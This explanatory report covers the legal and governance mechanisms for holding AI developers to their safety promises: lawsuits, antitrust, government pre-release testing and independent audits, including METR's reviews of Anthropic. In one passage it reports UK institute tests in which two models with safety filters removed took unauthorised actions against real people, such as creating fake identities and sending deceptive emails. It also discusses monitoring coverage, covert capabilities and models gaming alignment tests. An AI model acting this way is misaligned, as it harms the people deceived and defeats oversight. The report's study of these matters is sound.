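In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators may therefore be comparing what the companies said with what they did. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, when the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

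State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and Florida has already used them to sue over a specific safety promise. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new "superalignment" team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, to work on controlling AI that is smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into that period. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging among other things that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The two sides could argue about how much computing power the team should have received before it was dissolved.

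Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. In September, the state also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which could affect the company much more than a fine. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

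Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that Idaho's attorney general complained that the company had misled people into believing that ChatGPT "puts safety first". That claim is harder to disprove than a numerical promise such as 20 per cent, and courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer would rely on. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's reply that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

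### Misleading investors

Investors can sue for securities fraud if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and this caused them a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring a case, without proving that investors lost money. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a false statement in its registration document without proving that the company knew it was false.

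These laws will matter more as AI developers go public. Alphabet and Meta already have public shareholders, and Anthropic filed a registration statement in 2026. But that year's prominent AI safety suits came from states, customers and nonprofits, not from shareholders alleging a broken promise.

A company can protect itself against investors by warning them frankly about risks, but others can use those warnings against it. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' statements about how dangerous AI could be, including one from Anthropic's registration document.

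### Carelessness

Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary safety practice can therefore become evidence against a company that never promised to follow it, once the practice is common and experts support it.

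Following common practice does not by itself prove that a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, although most tugs did not have them. Likewise, an AI developer could not excuse itself just by showing that its rivals also skipped safety tests. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as the legal standard, so a company that breaks an unusually strict promise may still have been careful enough.

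Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in early November 2025, with claims that included negligence and wrongful death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. They argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. Florida's suit also includes a negligence claim, and alleges that OpenAI tested this model for one week when it needed months. But negligence law does little when a company releases a dangerous model that happens to hurt no one.

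### Contracts and insurance

A customer whose contract includes a promise can sue for breach without proving that the company lied. In November 2026 a federal judge let subscribers pursue contract and deception claims against Anthropic over a plan advertised as offering "5x or 20x more usage", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The judge decided only that the claims were plausible, and they concern usage limits, not safety. A business customer could get similar rights over safety by getting a developer's testing promises into its contract.

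Governments can do the same when they buy AI. They could make testing a condition of payment, end the contract if the developer skips a test, and seek extra damages if it knowingly lied to get paid. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks says the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. This is a useful standard for voluntary AI promises, most of which would fail at least the last requirement.

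An insurer can charge a careless developer more, require tests as a condition of cover, or refuse a claim if the developer lied in its application. INPO's inspection grades, for example, affect nuclear plants' premiums. But insurance can discipline a developer only over risks that insurers will cover. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint points out. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit.

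### Whistleblowers, rivals and the public

Employees are often the first to know that their company has skipped a test, and they can give evidence to people with the power to punish it. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law to the authorities. Fox Business reports that Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes an email in which Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, told the board that the company was putting products and revenue first and safety third.

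Customers, voters and journalists can put pressure on a company without legal proof, but they may lose interest. After protests by employees, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the promise in 2025. Wildeford uses this case to argue that companies can withdraw commitments whenever they like with few immediate consequences.

### A skipped test

Suppose a company publishes a promise to test its models before release, then releases one without testing it. A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers.

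The FTC would have a fairly strong deception case, even if the company meant to test when it wrote the sentence. The company left the sentence on its website while selling an untested model, so customers could reasonably have believed that it had done the test. The FTC presumes that explicit claims like this one matter to customers, and it could bring the case even if the criminal had never attacked the hospital.

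Investors would have more trouble winning a lawsuit. If the company meant to run the test when it made the promise, the promise was not a lie, and American law gives listed companies extra protection for statements about the future. The investors' case would be stronger if managers repeated the promise after they knew the test had been skipped. Investors would also have to show how much money the broken promise cost them. If the shares fell from $100 to $80 on a day when the company revealed both the skipped test and poor sales, investors could recover only the part of the $20 loss caused by the news of the skipped test.

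In a negligence case, the hospital could use the promise to show that the company knew about the risk and considered testing practical. The hospital could also show that other developers test their models. Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove, because the hospital would have to show that a test would probably have revealed the model's hacking ability and that the company would then have prevented the attack. If the company had planned to test only whether the model could help with biological weapons, skipping that test would not have caused the break-in.

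Suppose the company had instead written "We believe each company should test before release". In the White House accord, the companies similarly "believe" that each of them "should" put controls and audits in place, though they use the firmer "will" for holding regular meetings about standards. A writer in Homeland Security News Wire says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because no one could prove such statements false.

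| Claim | Effect of changing "will" to "we believe each company should" |
|---|---|
| Deception | Much weaker. The FTC would have to show that customers took the sentence to mean that this company tests its own models. |
| Securities fraud | Much weaker. Investors would have to show that the company did not hold this belief, or left out facts that made the statement misleading. |
| Negligence | Almost unchanged. The hospital can still point to other developers' practice, and the sentence still shows that the company considered testing sensible. |
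| Breach of contract | Much weaker, even if the sentence is in the contract, because the company has not clearly agreed to do anything. |

### Can rivals enforce the promise?

A developer can stop doing business on its own with a rival that skips the tests it promised to run. If several developers agree to do this, they may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A court might treat an agreement to deny the rival computing power as a boycott, and an agreement to delay their own new models until the rival complies as a cut in output.

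It is risky to defend a restriction on competition as a safety measure. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Companies have more freedom to share technical information. In 2014 federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the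 end of the Biden administration and did not replace them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together might attract antitrust scrutiny.

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together and on the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

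Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. They hope to represent paying customers nationwide, and argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to an agreement to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over 'illegal agreement'*.

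The subscribers rely largely on supportive public statements that the other companies' leaders made on the day of Amodei's essay. These may not be enough, because companies can say similar things without agreeing to act together. OpenAI's account of weeks of joint work might help show that the companies were in contact, but the subscribers would still need to prove an agreement to slow down.

Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. This is the latest reported ruling, and it does not settle whether the companies broke the law.

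Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, including loss of control and biological threats, but that would not by itself let companies punish a rival.

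For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of them also opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many welcomed official guidance. Several favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a proposed arrangement. One suggested using a standard-setting organisation under existing law, and another wanted the government to regulate AI developers directly.

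One of the experts doubted that agencies could weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. If that is right, developers could not justify jointly punishing a rival just by proving that the punishment made people safer. A business review letter would reduce the risk of a government case, but would not stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

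### Do legal risks make companies promise less?

People who want safer AI have a legal reason to collect public promises from companies, even when no statute requires those promises, because each one gives regulators and courts something definite to compare with a company's conduct. But if breaking a promise becomes expensive, a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

Suppose a promise is worth 10 to a company in goodwill, and the company has a 1-in-10 chance of breaking it. If the penalty is 50, the expected legal cost is 5, so the company makes the promise. If the penalty is 200, the expected cost is 20, so the company does not make the promise unless it can cut the chance of a breach below 1 in 20. Heavier penalties therefore lead to fewer promises, but the public can trust the remaining ones more.

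Anthropic softened its promises in February 2026. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, though the company's stated reason was competition.

A company that promises less can still face some legal claims. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose something, although they can word it cautiously. An injured person can sue for negligence without relying on any promise. However, if most developers stopped both testing and promising to test, that person would lose useful evidence of what careful companies do, and would have to persuade a court that the whole industry was careless.

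## How do governments test AI models by agreement?

Governments can ask developers to hand over a model for testing before release, while there is still time to fix it. Lawsuits usually begin after release, and often after the model has hurt someone. No US federal statute or British law requires developers to agree to this testing. Developers can benefit from it because government testers may know classified details about weapons and hacking that a company could not lawfully obtain.

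### The text of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to do two jobs. Three bodies were to lead the work: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

Their first job was to build the classified hacking test that the NSA's director uses to identify "covered frontier models", and to set its threshold. The test measures only hacking, so at least as the order is worded, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

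The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can also ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can help officials choose the partners. Early access for these partners is meant to make critical infrastructure more secure, presumably by letting them find their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

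The order places this window before a model's release to the partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, so the public could wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer that offered three days would still meet the order's terms. The order doesn't set a pass mark, require anyone to sign off on a model, or oblige a developer to act on what the testers find.

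The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing, section 3(c), protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Under section 5, federal agencies keep any authority that other laws give them, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. A developer that thought testing had turned into licensing could not sue under section 3(c), and would have to show that the government had broken some other law.

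A classified threshold also has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments may object.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. They still had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them afterwards.

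According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials from across the administration would run the review.

The limit on employees' use of the model could be the most demanding part of the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier governance proposals often missed internal deployment, where a company uses a model it has not released. If a developer relies on its newest model to write code or run experiments, losing it for a month is expensive even if the release date does not move.

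Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testers then examine a model close to the one customers will get, but if they find a serious flaw, the developer may have little time to fix it before the planned launch.

Reports differ on whether AI companies saw the framework before the meeting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. The reports could both be right if the companies had commented on a draft but not seen the final text.

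Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies came to Washington for the meeting, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. The government can download an open model's weights after release and test the model without the developer's agreement. But nobody can recall the weights if the test goes badly, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

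Many of the best open models are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a former adviser to the Biden White House said the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost the administration probably did not intend. Some American developers of open models also dislike the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and that they did not know whether they could submit their own models for review. Smaller developers also worried that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private.

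These complaints partly contradict each other, because a review that only burdened companies would not disadvantage those that escaped it. But the review may also bring some benefit. A developer could tell a bank or hospital choosing between two models that it had been through federal testing, although the customer could not find out what the government had tested or how well the model had done.

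### One testing centre, three names

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the renamed centre's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks.

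By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer. In late 2024, however, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both.

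The centre has since stopped publishing its evaluations, according to the Associated Press. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November article by the same agency, reports that members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ordered the halt, but it is a weak source for that claim.

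The centre still publishes guidance. In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one if the centre keeps its findings secret.

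The centre is also short of leaders and money. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, while FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, spends about 130 times as much.

Executive Order 14409 gives NIST only a consulting role, even though NIST houses the centre that has been testing models by agreement since 2024. The NSA knows much more about hacking but has less reason to publish its findings, and the order does not require it to.

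### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government established its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release, and the government said from the start that it would not be a regulator.

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not given the institute this access, which ministers had no power to compel.

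The institute's access later improved. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and it reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tried to break. It had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had come from leading AI companies. Their expertise matters because the institute has no legal powers, and a developer is more likely to give up its engineers' time if it expects to learn something.

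| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| How it gets models | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Publishes results of model tests? | Stopped by August 2026 | Yes, some |
| Power to block a release | None of its own, but its department controls exports | None |

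The institute's tests in July 2026 show how much access developers now allow. According to Nolan, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an internet connection and turned off important safety filters. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The 19 actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

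The institute disclosed all this and began building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring. The disclosure must have been embarrassing, so it is some evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome findings, at least about its own tests. The episode also shows that government testing can put the public at risk, especially when testers remove a model's safeguards to see everything it can do.

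If a developer refuses access or ignores a finding, the institute can tell ministers, warn other governments or publish what it knows. Publication would probably put the most pressure on the developer. But the institute needs the same few companies to hand over their next models, so it has a reason to keep disagreements private.

British testing also depends on the US government. In June 2026, Washington imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that covered every foreign national, which, as written, included the institute's British staff. Conner notes that the August framework might also stop American developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

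Singapore relies more on private testers. In 2025 a government-backed pilot paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, which examined finished applications instead of the underlying models. Testers can use this approach to detect bad advice from a hospital chatbot without access to an unreleased model, but it is not designed to test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

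### Could Anthropic have said no?

Anthropic was already cooperating with the US government when the government acted against it in June 2026. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for ways around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

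On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of the letter described by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

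The two sides explained the order differently. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specific details. It understood that officials were worried about one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a workaround.

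Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own risk assessment, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot judge which side was right without seeing that assessment.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reports that he withdrew the remaining controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic made these promises while it could not sell its best models, so they were barely voluntary.

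The government's legal position may be weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested otherwise. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it.

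A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks, a court may never decide whether they were lawful. A threat can still work without a court's approval, as it did when Anthropic complied with the order the same day despite publicly disagreeing with it.

Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, linked those controls to the testing scheme in an explicit warning to developers. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

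How much pressure this creates depends on whether cooperating makes a shutdown less likely. Suppose a month's review would cost a developer $100 million and a shutdown would cost $500 million. Submitting the model makes financial sense if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 20 percentage points. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because months of goodwill and thousands of hours of testing did not spare it a shutdown.

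Cooperation might even increase the risk. When members of the committee asked Kessler who had assessed the models, he pointed to the same Commerce Department centre that tests models by agreement. A developer that gives the centre full access may be helping the government build a case for controls. That is partly desirable, since a test is of little use if nobody can act on the result. But developers will be more candid if they know in advance what kind of result leads to controls, and the government has not published a standard for this.

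Other companies did take part after June. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. Fear of export controls may explain some of this cooperation. But OpenAI had been sharing models with the government since 2024, so it might well have cooperated anyway.

The government can also put pressure on developers as a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could limit federal agencies' use of its products, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It did not involve refusing a test, but developers that hope for federal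 contracts will have noticed the designation.

In response to the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A licensing statute would at least give developers published criteria and a way to appeal. The present arrangement provides neither, and the government can still take a developer's model off the market.

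### What happens if a model fails?

Suppose testers discover, on day 25 of a 30-day review, that a new model can break into the systems that control a power grid. They tell the developer, which agrees that the problem is serious, delays the launch and fixes it. Voluntary testing works well in this case because the testers need no court order, know what an attack on a power grid would involve, and get access to the model before any criminal can.

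If the developer thought the testers were exaggerating and decided to launch on time, the British institute could only warn people. In the United States, the testers could not stop the launch under Executive Order 14409 either, but the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June. It could do so within hours, much faster than a legislature could act.

But export controls are a clumsy way to deal with such a model. They restrict foreigners' access, so a developer that could reliably check its users' nationality might go on selling the model to Americans, including criminals. They would also do little about an open model that people had already downloaded. The legal case for controls would be even harder to make if the testers had found a danger with no obvious link to foreign governments, such as a tendency to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves.

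A good result can mislead people outside the process, because they don't learn what it means. The developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model, and customers might take this as a general guarantee of safety when the NSA had looked only at hacking. Officials could correct that impression by publishing which models they had tested, how long each test lasted and which dangers it covered. This would not require a new statute or reveal their methods.

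## How do independent audits of AI companies work?

People use the word "audit" for three kinds of outside check on an AI developer. An auditor may test what a model can do, review compliance by comparing what the company did with what it promised, or judge whether keeping the promise would make anyone safer. A company that has passed one kind of audit can therefore easily sound as though it has passed all three.

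Suppose a developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, and to add safeguards if a model completes more than 60 per cent of the test's tasks.

| Job | What the outsider does | A good result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Runs the hacking tasks | The model completes 40 per cent | The company may not test its next model |
| Reviewing compliance | Checks the records of every release | The company tested every model and added safeguards when it had to | The 60 per cent limit may be far too high |
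| Judging adequacy | Compares the tasks and the limit with the danger | The limit is sensible | The company may ignore it |

The chemical industry's certifiers reviewed compliance without judging adequacy, and researchers found no discernible effect on emissions. Audits of AI companies have also mostly reviewed compliance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have largely tested models through external interfaces before release.

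In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make the case for having outside reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They argue that these reviews can make compliance more likely and can reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are expense, the risk of leaking secrets and damage to the company's reputation if the review goes badly. Reviewers also need commitments specific enough to check, which many published frameworks lack.

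In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

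### From scope to remedy

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write its own code. An auditor comes to verify the developer's claims that automated monitors check at least 99 per cent of the agents' sessions and that staff look at every serious alert within a day.

The two sides begin with the audit's scope. If they limit it to products customers can buy, the auditor will never examine the claim, because these agents work only inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They list four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

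The auditor then needs a standard to measure against. The company chose the figure of 99 per cent, so an auditor who accepts it is checking only compliance. To judge whether the figure is adequate, the auditor needs a different standard, such as a regulation or industry best practice, which may not exist.

The auditor then needs access, which might mean a summary from the company or permission to search the logs and interview staff. Some of this material would be valuable to a rival, so the company might show it to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

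How the auditor gathers evidence matters as much as how much they gather. If the auditor picks 300 sessions at random and finds that the monitors checked every one, the claim looks sound. If the monitors had missed 1 session in 100, a random sample of 300 would have included at least one missed session about 95 per cent of the time. The same result would be very weak evidence if the company had picked the sessions. Even a random sample of this size would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions, and that failure could be an agent breaking into another company's computers.

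The company should get a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor finalizes the findings. The findings also become outdated quickly. For example, a developer might replace the monitor the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each conclusion state its assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes a regulator get the full one. An auditor who finds, for example, that a company's monitors cover only 80 per cent of sessions cannot make the company close the gap. The paper recommends that the company make a named senior employee responsible for its response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and refer serious unresolved problems to the board. If the board does nothing and no statute applies,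 the auditor can complain publicly, provided the contract allows it.

### How much confidence does an audit justify?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how safe the company is. An auditor could find serious failings at a high level or give a clean report at a low one.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice in AI, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company more broadly. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon.

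AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. At the levels auditors can reach today, a company that tried to deceive them might succeed.

That limitation matters a great deal when an audit is meant to show that a company kept a promise it had a strong commercial reason to break, such as a promise to slow down, but less when the auditor and the company both want to find problems.

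### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how these choices work in practice. In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The section under review in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight numbered claims, so a reviewer can accept some and reject others. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm from misaligned models.

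The METR team based its review only on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic withheld from the public. The team could assess whether the argument was coherent but could not check the report against the company's systems, so the review was mostly a judgement about adequacy. The team itself called the review "relatively lightweight".

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic is working hard to increase its models' capabilities, so the conclusion will not stay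 reassuring for long.

Examples in the withheld material also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the redacted report would probably have overrated it, which is perhaps the strongest argument for confidential access that this case offers.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for not blocking a fairly harsh review. But when a company holds a veto, the public may never hear about the reviews it blocks.

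METR got much more access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of that speedup to AI.

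METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The public therefore saw less of the evidence than before. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

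In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement but had no power to reclassify the models.

### Can auditors work with secret evidence?

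Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information will never be enough, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and require expertise to interpret. Auditors review these details on the public's behalf.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly verify or refute.

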